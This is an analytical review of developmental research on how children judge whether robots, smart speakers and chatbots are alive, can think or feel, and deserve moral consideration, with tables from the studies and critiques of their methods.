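There is good evidence that children's answers don't fit neatly into the old categories of living thing and machine. Bernstein (2006) tested 60 children aged 4 to 7 at the Children's Museum of Pittsburgh for *Searching for Signs of Intelligent Life*, a master's thesis that led to an often-cited 2008 article with Kevin Crowley. Each child looked at pictures of eight things, drew question cards such as "Which things need food or water?" and put a penny on every picture that fitted. For six of the eight things, the table gives the percentage of children who chose each one. The rover is a wheeled exploration robot.

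| | Cat | Plant | Humanoid robot | Rover | Computer | Doll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is alive | 100% | 63% | 42% | 37% | 13% | 5% |
| Grows | 92% | 93% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Needs food or water | 98% | 95% | 7% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| Moves by itself | 100% | 5% | 83% | 83% | 0% | 5% |
| Thinks | 90% | 0% | 60% | 58% | 27% | 3% |
| Feels happy or sad | 93% | 10% | 37% | 30% | 3% | 12% |
| Comes from a factory | 2% | 12% | 93% | 92% | 85% | 82% |

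Most of the children said that the robots could think, but hardly any said that the robots ate or grew. About 42 percent called the humanoid robot alive, but only 7 percent thought it needed food or water. Nearly all the children who called a robot alive also said that it came from a factory. For the plant, 95 percent knew that it needed food or water, but only 63 percent called it alive. A child who says that a toy is alive may therefore not mean that it is an organism, and questions about eating and growing are a better way to find out whether the child thinks it is one.

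Movement seems to have mattered a lot, as it did for the children Piaget questioned. Children credited the most intelligence to the four things that most of them thought could move by themselves: the person, the cat and the two robots. The humanoid robot's face and limbs made little difference, since the rover scored nearly as high. In *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, Somanader (2008) showed preschoolers one of three robots and found that they attributed more psychological properties to a robot that behaved more like a living thing. Their answers about biology and mechanics did not vary with the robot's behavior. This suggests that young children adjust their views of a robot's mind to what it does, without concluding that it has a body like theirs.

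Smart speakers can talk but cannot move. In an exploratory study, Xu and Warschauer (2020) found that children gave conversational agents, too, a mixture of animate and inanimate properties. Festerling's *Alexa, what are you* tried to find out which qualities children regard as human or machine-like without giving them a list. The study used a version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine. Researchers put Alexa and Google Assistant in two German classrooms and told 27 children aged 6 to 10 that a programmer in the background could control the assistants. Groups of five or six children had half an hour to work out which assistant, if either, he was controlling, although he was actually controlling neither.

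Most of the children decided that a man was behind Google Assistant rather than Alexa, largely because Google Assistant was slower. Lukas, aged nine, reasoned that the man probably had to look things up first. He was convinced that Alexa was a machine because it gave the population of Asia immediately and in great detail. When Alexa could not say whether polar bears live at the South Pole, he remarked that a human would at least have understood the question. When Google Assistant said it had no screen to show what a human looks like, Elisa, aged six, said that a human could describe one. Another child asked Google Assistant a rude question about a classmate, and it switched off. Lukas took this as a sign of human control because he thought a person would choose to ignore such a remark.

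Festerling concludes that the children had firm ideas about how machines differ from people, and that they may regard voice assistants as a separate kind of thing. The game supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the children were looking for a hidden man and so had to tell human from machine. Nobody asked them whether the machine was alive or a third kind of thing.

### Age and experience

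If mixed answers are a sign of immaturity, older children should give fewer of them. According to Weisman's review of the research, they do when the question is about biology. In most studies, only very young children are at all unsure whether robots are living creatures. But people of all ages readily describe robots as planning, remembering and reasoning. The findings on feelings and social relationships are inconsistent.

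Some of these descriptions become more common with age. Bernstein recounts a 1995 study by Scaife and van Duuren, who asked whether various things had a brain, or a kind of brain different from a human one. About half the five-year-olds said a robot did, but only a fifth said a computer did. Seven-year-olds said each machine had one nearly as often as adults did.

The evidence on feelings is harder to interpret. Severson and Carlson describe a study by Melson and colleagues in which 7- to 15-year-olds played with the robot dog AIBO. Only 21 percent said it was alive, while 74 percent said it could have feelings, and the researchers found no significant differences between age groups. Yet an account of the same study in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, mentions a trend for older children to see AIBO as less real. Both reports can be accurate if the trend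 was small. The researchers compared children of different ages rather than following the same children as they grew up.

The interpretation of children's answers also depends on what counts as a property of living things. A computer stores and retrieves information, so a ten-year-old who says that it remembers is using the word as most adults would. That answer is consistent with seeing the computer as a clever machine. Saying that a speaker has feelings is better evidence for a new category, because few adults would say so.

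Experience with machines might also change children's views. Bernstein asked parents how much their children had seen, read and learned about robots. Children with little experience who thought a robot was alive tended to think it was intelligent too. The two judgements were less closely connected in children with more experience, who also thought the robots were more intelligent overall. This suggests that children learn to separate intelligence from life, but the children with more experience were also older on average, so age may explain some of the difference.

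Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg (2022), in *Exploring children’s exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations of life*, extended this work to 143 American children aged 7 to 11 and their parents. They showed the children nine pictures and asked them to tick the ones that fitted each of 15 descriptions. Five were about biology: being alive, growing, needing food or water, moving without help and dying of old age. Another five were about intelligence, such as learning, calculating and remembering. The last five, which the researchers called psychology, were about feeling happy or sad, sensing how someone else feels, feeling pain, feeling bad about doing wrong, and making a choice. Each thing therefore got three scores from 0 to 5. These are the averages for seven of the nine:

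| | Biology | Intelligence | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.73 | 2.91 | 3.83 |
| Cats | 3.32 | 1.07 | 2.48 |
| Plants | 2.55 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Voice assistants | 0.28 | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid robots | 0.52 | 2.01 | 0.85 |
| Smartphones | 0.32 | 2.48 | 0.62 |
| Dolls | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

Children mostly saw plants as alive but not intelligent, and voice assistants as intelligent but not alive. Older children rated voice assistants as more intelligent than younger children did. But voice assistants scored less than one out of five for psychology, and dolls scored more than half as much as voice assistants. Children who attributed psychology to a voice assistant often attributed some biology to it too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.44, compared with 0.18 between intelligence and biology. Festerling and colleagues suggest that children see intelligence as something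 machines share with living things, but attribute feelings mainly to machines that seem a little alive.

The researchers also scored each child's exposure to voice assistants from 0 to 7, giving points for things such as using one, using it regularly, and having one at home or in the bedroom. Children with more exposure attributed slightly more psychology to technology, with a correlation of 0.17. Exposure explained about 3 percent of the differences between children on that score. It had no significant connection with the scores for intelligence or biology, or with any of the scores for living things. Even if exposure made no difference, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of getting at least one significant result out of six by luck.

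Festerling and colleagues report some evidence that children with more exposure also draw a stronger psychological distinction between living things and technology, but the effect disappeared when they controlled for the children's general attitude to technology. Their measure also compares each child's scores for living things and for technology with the average for each, so it does not show how different the two seem to the child. The average psychology score was 2.28 for living things and 0.60 for technology. A child who gave living things 2.28 and technology 2.06 would be treating them almost alike, but would count as drawing a strong distinction because 2.06 is far above the average for technology.

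The sample also has problems. The researchers recruited families through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered $2.30 for a valid response. They received 280 responses and threw out 137 that failed checks such as a minimum completion time or a simple sum. They acknowledge that an adult pretending to be both parent and child could still have passed. About four-fifths of the remaining parents had a college degree, and only ten of the children were 11.

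The score of 3.73 for human biology is suspiciously low. Children of 7 and over surely know that people are alive, eat, grow, move and die, and Bernstein's younger participants, who answered with an adult in the room, gave people 4.97 out of 5 on a similar set of questions. Some of the online respondents were probably careless. This might also help to explain the odd finding that children with a more negative attitude to technology attributed less biology to humans, cats and plants, since someone who clicked at random could easily have scored as both hostile to technology and ignorant of basic biology.

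This is the most detailed evidence so far on whether voice assistants are changing children's basic categories, and it points to a small effect or none. It cannot show whether today's children differ from earlier generations, because all the participants grew up after voice assistants came on the market.

### Playing or believing

Festerling and colleagues say they do not know whether a child who ticked a box for Alexa thought it could sense feelings or only hoped it could. The child may also have been pretending, and the best-known study in this field shows how much that possibility matters.

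In 2001 and 2002, Kahn and colleagues gave 80 children, aged from almost three to just over six, two dogs to play with: AIBO, a robot with many sensors, and a soft toy of about the same size. An interviewer asked questions during play, such as whether AIBO would eat a dog biscuit the interviewer was holding out. On average, 25 percent of the children said AIBO was alive, 46 percent said it had biological properties and 66 percent said it had mental states. The figures for the soft toy were 20, 48 and 64 percent, so the children's answers hardly distinguished it from the robot. Severson and Carlson quote much the same figures for AIBO as evidence of how children see robots, but leave out those for the soft toy.

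The children did behave differently with AIBO and the soft toy. The researchers counted 143 times when a child startled at AIBO or shrank from it, and one with the soft toy. Children tried to get a response from AIBO 683 times, for example by putting a ball in front of it and telling it to kick, and from the soft toy 180 times. They were rough with the soft toy 184 times and with AIBO 39 times. They also made the soft toy hop, bark or fetch 207 times, but did this with AIBO only 20 times. In a 2002 University of Washington article, *Can mechanical pets teach kids life lessons*, Batya Friedman, one of the researchers, explained that children have a rich fantasy life with stuffed animals, whereas AIBO gives cues that prompt a real social rapport.

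Kahn and colleagues argue that the behaviour is evidence against pretence, since a child who flinches from AIBO must believe it could be a threat. But people also flinch from a jack-in-the-box. A child who has seen AIBO kick a ball has good reason to offer it another, whatever the child thinks it is. Nor does the child need to make AIBO hop, since it can walk by itself. The behaviour shows that these children knew the two dogs were different, but it is much weaker evidence that they believed one of them had a mind.

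The setting may explain why the answers were so similar. When an adult asks a three-year-old whether the stuffed dog in her lap feels happy, she has good reason to treat the question as part of the game. Bernstein's participants, who were somewhat older and looked at pictures, rarely attributed lifelike qualities to the doll. Only 3 percent said that it could think, compared with 60 percent for the humanoid robot. If they had simply been playing along, they should have said this about the doll as often as about the robot.

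Severson and Carlson describe the two possibilities as "behaving as" and "behaving as if". A child who behaves as if a robot were sad is knowingly pretending, while a child who behaves towards it as sad believes that it is. If the answers are pretence, the case for a new category fails, because categories reflect what people think things really are. Pretence is common enough to be a serious possibility. About two-thirds of children aged 3 to 7 have an imaginary companion, give a toy a personality or act out a character.

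Severson and Carlson doubt that children are pretending, mainly because children have less creative control over a robot than over a teddy bear. A child decides what a teddy bear is like and can change its mood at will, but a robot comes with a personality that somebody else designed. Batman also comes with a set personality, and children usually pretend to be him instead of inventing a new character for him. The two researchers add that children who build or control a robot may regain creative freedom. That would apply to the children who wrote characters for their toys in the study by Xiao and colleagues, so their remarks about those toys may be closer to pretend play than remarks about Alexa.

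Research on adults suggests another possibility, that a child can be polite to a smart speaker without believing it has feelings to hurt. Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that adults gave a computer tutor more polite feedback when they gave it on the same computer than when they filled in a paper form. Yet the same adults said it was inappropriate to attribute human traits to computers. Nass thought they were applying social habits without thinking, while the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people in such situations knowingly join in a pretence.

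Severson and Carlson propose several ways to separate pretence from belief. Researchers could ask children directly, or have them sort robots, people and dolls into "real", "pretend" or both. A child who calls the doll's feelings pretend and the robot's real is drawing the relevant distinction. The question has to be about feelings, because AIBO itself is both a real robot and a pretend dog. Researchers could also check whether children who are better at pretending attribute more to robots. Severson and Woodard's later result for children with invisible friends fits this idea, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

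A better test would measure how firmly children believe their answers. Preschoolers can pretend to feed a doll and still expect the food to be there afterwards. If a child says that AIBO will eat a biscuit, a researcher could ask the child to choose between leaving the last one for AIBO and giving it to a hungry real dog. A child who was only pretending would readily give it to the dog.

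## Does it think and feel?

A child who has decided that a smart speaker is a machine may still wonder whether it is clever, has thoughts of its own or gets upset when people shout at it. Intelligence means being able to solve problems and know things. Having a mind means thinking for oneself, making choices and being able to tell good from bad. Experience means feeling pain, hunger, fear or happiness. A chess program is highly intelligent in this sense, but few adults believe that it gets upset when it loses.

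Children also distinguish between intelligence and psychology. In the survey by Festerling and colleagues, desktop computers scored 2.11 out of 5 for intelligence and 0.46 for psychology, an even larger gap than for voice assistants. A human shape hardly affected the intelligence ratings, since humanoid robots scored no higher than computers.

### What makes a robot clever

*How smart are the smart toys?* (Druga, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared a robot with an animal at the same task to find out why children think a machine is clever, which children can't explain by ticking a picture. The 30 children, aged 4 to 10, and 23 parents took part separately. Some parents had more than one child in the study.

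Each participant watched six videos on a tablet, three of a mouse and three of the small robot Cozmo, searching for cheese in a maze. In one video of each, the mouse or robot searched strategically and never returned to a place it had already tried. In another, it was lucky and found the cheese without a wrong turn. In the third, it wandered at random and often repeated paths. After every video, participants rated how smart the mouse or robot was from 1 to 5, and they later chose the smarter of the two and explained their choice. They also steered a Cozmo through a Lego maze, using a laptop that showed only the view from its camera.

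The researchers had designed the videos to make the mouse and the robot equal, but most children and most parents chose the robot. One seven-year-old said that robots "are already smart". The child's mother disagreed, saying the robot just went around until it saw the cheese. About half the participants thought both the mouse and the robot were smarter than they were.

The lucky mouse got higher ratings than the other mice, apparently because it was quick, but the lucky robot got lower ratings than the other robots because people suspected that someone had given it the answer in advance. Strategic and random searchers got similar ratings, whether they were mice or robots. People seem to have based their ratings more on the result and their existing beliefs about machines than on the quality of the search.

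The researchers sorted the explanations into six kinds. The table gives the percentage of each group who used each kind, and one person could use several.

| Kind of reason | Robot: ages 4–7 | Robot: ages 8–10 | Robot: parents | Mouse: ages 4–7 | Mouse: ages 8–10 | Mouse: parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses, such as smelling the cheese | 58% | 45% | 52% | 53% | 64% | 39% |
| Strategy | 26% | 91% | 30% | 32% | 64% | 70% |
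| Performance, such as speed | 32% | 36% | 9% | 26% | 18% | 17% |
| Mental abilities, such as memory | 37% | 0% | 35% | 26% | 9% | 43% |
| What kind of thing it is, or who controls it | 16% | 27% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Feelings or wants | 5% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

Hardly any of the children mentioned the robot's feelings or wants, so they could call a robot clever without attributing emotions to it. The exceptions were among the youngest. Liam, aged four, said the mouse was fast because it was hungry. He then decided the robot was even smarter and faster, and explained that it had been very hungry too.

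The older children talked about the robot's strategy far more than the younger ones. The percentages fit groups of 19 younger and 11 older children, so the 91 percent figure would mean ten of the 11 older children. The researchers also report that younger children referred to the mouse's feelings or wants significantly more often, but three children account for that difference.

Both children and adults were confused about programming. A nine-year-old thought the mouse was smarter because humans had programmed the robot, while an eight-year-old thought the programming helped the robot through the maze. A five-year-old first said the robot found its way with its brain, then that it was too little to have one, and finally that it must use its eyes.

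In 21 of the 30 pairs, the parent and child agreed on which one was smarter. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most people chose the robot. If three-quarters of the children and three-quarters of the parents did so, about 19 pairs would agree by chance.

The ratings of the six videos are better evidence of parental influence. Children aged 8 to 10 agreed with their own parents more than younger children did, and more than unrelated participants agreed with each other. Druga and colleagues conclude that parents heavily influence how children see a machine's intelligence by the age of eight. That is a bold conclusion to draw from only about ten older children. Older children may rate more like adults in general, and the researchers did not compare them with other people's parents alone. Parents and children also gave different reasons, with only 30 percent of parents mentioning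 the robot's strategy.

### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

Solving a maze requires no feelings, so the maze study provides little evidence about whether children attribute experience to machines. Flanagan and colleagues asked the 4- to 11-year-olds in their study about both mind and experience. The children watched Alexa answer a man's questions, a Roomba turn away from furniture while cleaning a carpet, and the humanoid robot Nao gesture as it recited lines from a film. About four in five already knew Alexa and two in three knew Roomba, but only one in nine knew Nao.

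The answers fell into three groups, Experience, Mind and Moral Treatment, but which answers grouped together depended on the device. Children who said Roomba chose to move also tended to say it felt pain or hunger. Children who said Alexa could think tended to say it had feelings and could get upset, but answers about hunger, pain and ticklishness formed a separate group. The researchers see Alexa as a mind without a body, and compare how children think about it to how they think about God, spirits and the dead.

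These groups show only which answers go together, not how many children believe that Alexa thinks. In Duke University's *Roomba is like your pet and Alexa is like your friend*, researcher Tamar Kushnir said that children thought Alexa could think, feel emotion and tell right from wrong. But Alexa's average score for Mind was 1.06 on the scale from 0 to 3, or about "a little bit", so many children must have given lower scores.

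Nao, a robot with a face, averaged 1.19 for Mind, and Roomba, a silent vacuum cleaner, averaged 0.66. The researchers tested whether Alexa and Nao were less than half a point apart, which they counted as equivalent, and found that they were. That margin is generous, given that Nao and Roomba differed by only 0.53. Children clearly attributed more mind to Alexa, a talking cylinder, than to Roomba, and nearly as much as to Nao.

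For Experience, Nao averaged 0.83 and Roomba 0.35. Nao's lead over Alexa was almost as large as its lead over Roomba (effect sizes of 0.49 and 0.57, usually considered moderate). Alexa and Roomba did not differ significantly, so a voice gave Alexa an advantage in thinking but not in feeling pain or hunger. Nao had a face and could talk, move and gesture, so the study cannot show which of these made the difference.

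Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers calculated the scores. They seem to have averaged the answers within groups of questions that differed by device. The questions about having feelings and getting upset would then count towards Experience for Nao but towards Mind for Alexa. If children are more willing to say that a device has feelings than that it gets hungry, this would raise Alexa's Mind score and lower its Experience score. In a supplement, the researchers compared the devices one question at a time, which avoids this problem.

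All the scores fell with age. The Mind score fell by 0.16 points with each year of age, and the Experience score by between 0.18 and 0.25 points, depending on the device. The fall in Experience was steepest for Nao. Extrapolating from Nao's average at the mean age of seven and a half gives an Experience score of about 1.7 for a four-year-old and close to zero for an eleven-year-old. Nao's score may have fallen faster partly because it started higher.

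The children also rated each device on a scale from 0 (very like a computer) to 5 (very like a person). Roomba averaged 0.95, Alexa 1.07 and Nao 2.08, all on the computer side, and age made no significant difference. Four-year-olds evidently knew that the devices were closer to computers than to people, yet credited them with more thoughts and feelings than older children did. Children who gave a device a higher Mind score also rated it as slightly more like a person, but Experience scores were not related to this rating.

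An experiment with older children gives more direct evidence that they distinguish between mental abilities. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 95 children aged 6 to 9 four Nao robots that differed only in colour. They described one as able to understand, remember and choose, one as able to feel happiness, sadness and love, one as able to feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and one as able to do none of these things. Children rated the robot with emotions as the nicest, giving it an average of 2.55 out of 3. They most wanted to learn from the robot that could understand and remember, though the difference between it and the robot with emotions could be due to chance. Children aged eight and over clearly preferred it as a teacher to the robot with bodily feelings.

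That preference grew because older children lost interest in learning from a robot that could only get hungry or tired. Younger children drew this distinction less clearly. However, the researchers had told the children what each robot could do, so the experiment shows how children respond when told that a robot has feelings, but not whether they would have attributed feelings to it on their own.

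### Hitting it, and whether it could have chosen otherwise

Most children in the study by Flanagan and colleagues objected to hitting or yelling at the devices. On a scale from 0 for "okay" to 3 for "not okay a lot", the averages were 1.95 for Alexa, 1.92 for Nao and 1.84 for Roomba. These scores were much higher than those for Mind or Experience. They did not differ significantly between the three devices, although children had rated the devices quite differently on both Mind and Experience. The scores for hitting and yelling fell by 0.14 points with each year of age.

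Children who thought that a device could feel pain or fear objected more to mistreating it. But many who denied that it had such feelings still said that hitting it was at least a little bit wrong. One ten-year-old explained that yelling might break the microphone sensors, and another said that the robot would feel really sad. Teresa Flanagan pointed out in a Duke University article that the device is also somebody's property. Since children can rate mistreatment as wrong out of concern for the device or for its owner, a high rating is weak evidence that a child thinks the device has feelings.

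The researchers also told the children short stories about each device. In one, somebody had programmed Roomba to clean only the bedroom, and that day it was cleaning the bedroom. In others, Roomba hurt someone's toe while cleaning, or Alexa said something that made a person cry. Nao's stories included both kinds of harm. The children said whether the device had acted on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do what it did or could have chosen otherwise.

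| Answer | Alexa | Roomba | Nao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its programmed task on purpose | 68% | 72% | 69% |
| Could have chosen not to do the task | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| Hurt the toe on purpose | – | 3% | 7% |
| Could have chosen not to hurt the toe | – | 74% | 82% |
| Made someone cry on purpose | 24% | – | 19% |
| Could have chosen not to make them cry | 79% | – | 84% |

In more than half of their answers, children said the devices could disobey their programming, but the odds of this answer fell by 37 percent with each year of age. For example, if half of six-year-olds said a device could disobey, about 39 percent of seven-year-olds and 28 percent of eight-year-olds would say so.

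Children were more likely to say that a device could have avoided harming someone than that it could have acted differently in the neutral story. Children up to age nine said the harm was avoidable more often than chance would predict, but ten- and eleven-year-olds did not. Perhaps younger children expect a device to care about people and override its instructions to protect them. The difference may also come from the stories themselves. In the neutral story, the child heard that someone had programmed the device to do one particular thing, whereas nobody had programmed Roomba to run over a toe, so a child could reasonably think it might have taken another route.

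Children who gave a device a higher Mind score were somewhat more likely to say it could have avoided the harm, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.29 after controlling for age. Those who said a device had hurt the toe on purpose tended instead to give it a higher Experience score, and for Roomba the correlation was 0.35. But only four children said Roomba had hurt the toe on purpose, so this correlation needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

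### Minds in a chatbot

A chatbot that invents a story with a child gives many more signs of a mind than Alexa did in those videos, where it gave short answers to a stranger. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied 23 American children aged 5 and 6, only two of whom had used an AI chatbot before. Each child told one story with Fluffo, an animated red panda whose words came from the language model GPT-4, another with a parent, and a last one with both. The sessions lasted up to ten minutes, and a researcher checked each of Fluffo's replies before the software read it aloud.

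Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. There were five questions of each kind, and the table shows the average number of yes answers.

| | Chatbot | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotions, such as being happy or sad | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
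| Knowledge, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The parents scored higher than Fluffo on all four, but Fluffo came close on knowledge. Its lowest score was for emotions, as expected from the results for voice assistants, but 3.57 out of 5 is still high for a computer program. The researchers also asked about wishes and intentions, but dropped those questions because more than half of the children had missing answers.

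Five-year-olds tend to say yes to questions, and this study could not detect that tendency. Yes is the right answer to almost any question about whether a parent can see, feel or learn, so a child who said yes to everything would appear to understand parents well. It would have helped to ask the same questions about a chair, where the right answer is no.

To learn more than the children could put into words, the researchers recorded their brain activity during the storytelling. The children wore a cap that shone near-infrared light into the head and measured how much came back. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and extra oxygen is an indirect sign that nearby brain cells are active. The analysis covered 18 of the 23 children and focused on areas behind the forehead, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think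 about what someone else knows or intends.

On the right side of this area, children who thought that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when the parent joined in (-0.66). There was no correlation when they were with the parent alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that children who believe the chatbot perceives them work harder to guess its intentions, and that a parent makes this easier by explaining what is going on.

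The two correlations may be a single finding. The researchers measured each child's activity in a session against that child's average across all three. A child who is above their own average in one session must be below it in another, so a strong positive correlation for one session makes a negative one elsewhere likely. Every child also had the session with both partners last, when Fluffo was no longer new.

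This measure also can't show that a child believed Fluffo had a mind. The area is active in other kinds of thinking too, and a child might work hard to follow an odd conversation without believing that the toy has a mind. Children with more activity there while alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared at the end. But the average for feeling scared was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, so a few frightened children could have produced this result. The children also rated their mood only once, after all three sessions.

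Children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo did not take more turns in the conversation or prefer it as a storytelling partner. This is weak evidence against the idea that seeing a mind in a device draws children to it, though a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Somewhat older children were more sceptical about feelings. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026) told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about "SmartBot", which could write texts and make pictures. The children watched it produce a story about space and a picture of a dog, but did not talk to it. About half said it could think for itself, make decisions and choose to do things. Only eight said it had feelings, and two said it was alive.

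Langer and colleagues compared SmartBot with the teacher, Ms. Shelby, on two sets of four questions. On agency, which covered thinking and choosing, SmartBot scored 0.43 out of 1 and Ms. Shelby 0.46. On experience, which included being alive, having feelings and having friends, SmartBot scored 0.26 and Ms. Shelby 0.54. Her scores are strangely low, since a six-year-old should say that a real teacher is alive, has feelings and has friends. The children may have treated Ms. Shelby as a character in a game. If so, she is a poor standard for comparison, and the similar agency scores are weak evidence that children see a generative AI as just as capable of thinking and choosing as a person.

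The children's ages could explain the difference in how they judged Fluffo's feelings and SmartBot's. Another possible explanation is that Fluffo had an expressive face and greeted each child by name, while SmartBot only produced texts and pictures on a screen. However, a face does not always lead children to think a robot has preferences. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (2026), young children inferred preferences from where a person looked but not from where a robot looked.

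### Why older children see less of a mind

Several other researchers have found the decline with age that Flanagan and colleagues report. Girouard (2021), in *Is the Device Always Right?*, found that children aged 4 and 5 attributed more humanlike characteristics to a new voice assistant than children aged 7 and 8 did. Girouard-Hallam, Streble and Danovitch (2021) studied an assistant that children already knew. According to Flanagan and colleagues' summary, children generally considered it smart and friendly, and younger ones were more willing to give it moral standing. *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots* covers three experiments with 415 children. The children generally thought that robots had some mental life, but older ones tended to deny that robots had experiences, as adults overwhelmingly did.

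Not every study finds a decline with age. Langer and colleagues found no significant connection between age and what children attributed to SmartBot, though with 37 children they could have missed a moderate one. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that children and adults gave similar answers about whether Alexa seemed like a real person, but the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of a higher answer could be more than four times as high in one group as in the other.

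In the survey by Festerling and colleagues, older children rated voice assistants as more intelligent than younger children did. As children grow up, they seem to become more selective about which qualities they attribute to machines, and feelings are among the first they stop attributing.

Some of the decline may reflect younger children's tendency to say yes, which Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out. Two questions help test this because neither had a yes-or-no answer. When children chose between a person and a computer, their answers did not change with age. When they chose between "had to" and "could choose", their answers changed a great deal, so a tendency to say yes is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

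Children's changing view of machines may be part of their general development, since they also attribute fewer humanlike abilities to animals and spiritual beings as they grow older. They may be learning that something can move or respond without being alive. They may also be coming to believe that humans are special and matter more than anything else.

The other explanation is experience with devices. A child who uses Alexa for years will often hear it fail, and may conclude that it doesn't really think. Some children reasoned this way. A six-year-old said Alexa could not get upset, because it had been unsure how to respond when the child tried to upset it. A seven-year-old said people send Roomba to clean and "it has to move no matter what". Flanagan similarly suggested to Duke University that older children have had more chances to discover Alexa's limits.

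The study offers little support for this explanation. Parents reported which of four kinds of device their child had used: home assistants, toy robots, appliances such as Roomba, and educational robots. Older children had used more kinds, but the number had no significant effect on any score. The decline in Experience was also steepest for Nao, which few children had seen. In Girouard's study, the voice assistant was new, so children had no earlier failures to remember, yet the older group still found it less humanlike. In the survey by Festerling and colleagues, children with more exposure to voice assistants attributed slightly more psychology to technology, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

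General development fits these results better than experience with devices does, but the evidence is not conclusive. Counting the kinds of device a child has encountered is a crude measure of experience. A child who once watched a Roomba at a friend's house gets the same score as one who uses it every morning, and nobody recorded how often the devices failed. Children may also learn about machines in general and apply that knowledge to an unfamiliar robot. A better study would follow children of the same age from the day their family first gets a device and record its failures.

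Chatbots provide another way to test the two explanations. If children stop believing that Alexa thinks because it keeps misunderstanding them, the belief should last longer with a chatbot that rarely does. If the change comes from growing up, a more fluent machine should make less difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the decline may come later, or be weaker, for generative AI, because it has no physical presence and makes the difference between machine and person less clear. Their result is consistent with that idea, but testing it would take many more children and a direct comparison with an older device.

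## Can it be wronged?

Something has moral standing if a person can wrong it for its own sake. Most people think an adult has full moral standing, an animal has at least some, and a rock has none. Someone who smashes a neighbour's phone wrongs the neighbour, not the phone. Researchers want to know whether children see a talking toy as more like the phone or the neighbour.

Researchers usually ask children whether it is okay to hit the device, and a child can say no for reasons unrelated to its moral standing. Hitting might break someone's property. It might be bad manners, which children often learn as rules without asking who would suffer. Or it might be bad for the child who does it, as when a parent stops a toddler from kicking a teddy bear because kicking is a bad habit.

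This ambiguity affects published results. In Melson and colleagues' study of the robot dog AIBO, children granted moral standing to AIBO 76 percent of the time and to a live dog 86 percent of the time. Two of the five questions were about throwing AIBO in the garbage and destroying it. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) object in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* that people might also say no to destroying an expensive computer, simply because it would be wasteful.

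### From feeling to standing

Many studies rely, often implicitly, on the argument that the device can be wronged because it can feel and anything that can feel can be wronged. The argument is valid, but children may not reason this way.

The results for Roomba suggest that children have reasons to object to mistreating a device besides believing it can feel. If that belief were their only reason, the children Flanagan and colleagues interviewed should have objected less to mistreating Roomba than to mistreating Nao, but they did not. Answers to a further question, about neglect, were slightly more closely related to answers about pain, fear and hunger (a loading of 0.40) than to those about hitting and yelling (0.32). Concern for property is a less likely reason to object to neglect, because ignoring a vacuum cleaner does not break it.

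It is also doubtful that children who think a robot can feel will therefore think it can be wronged. *Influence of Animallike Affective Non-verbal Behavior on Children's Perceptions* reports that children attributed more mental abilities to an animal-shaped robot when it expressed emotions as an animal would. Children who gave the robot more social attributes were less accepting of cruelty towards it, but this was not generally true of those who attributed more mental abilities to it. Children may care more about whether a robot is good company than about its mental abilities.

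Adults also distinguish having a mind from having moral standing, at least in what they write. Friedman and colleagues (2003) analysed over 3,000 postings in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog. Sixty percent of the forum members credited it with mental states, but only 12 percent of the postings treated it as having moral standing. This does not show that the other owners denied it moral standing, since few people raise the subject unprompted.

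### Robovie and the closet

Kahn and colleagues devised a way to mistreat a robot without damaging it. Their 90 participants, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, were mostly older than the children in other smart-toy studies. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot that a person secretly controlled. Robovie shook hands, talked about coral, complimented the child's shoes and asked for a hug.

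A second experimenter interrupted a game of I Spy while Robovie was guessing and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and, at the closet door, that it was scared of being alone in the dark. An interviewer then questioned the child for 50 minutes. The table shows the percentage of each age group that gave each answer.

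| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be sad | 70% | 73% | 46% | 64% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Stopping its turn was not all right | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| Robovie was right to call this unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
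| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
| Robovie should have a vote in presidential elections | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Robovie should get pay for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |

All the children said it would be fine to put a broom in the closet, 98 percent said it would be wrong to put a person there, and about half said it would be wrong to put the robot Robovie there. Only 14 percent called Robovie a living being, so many of those who objected did not think it had to be alive to deserve better treatment.

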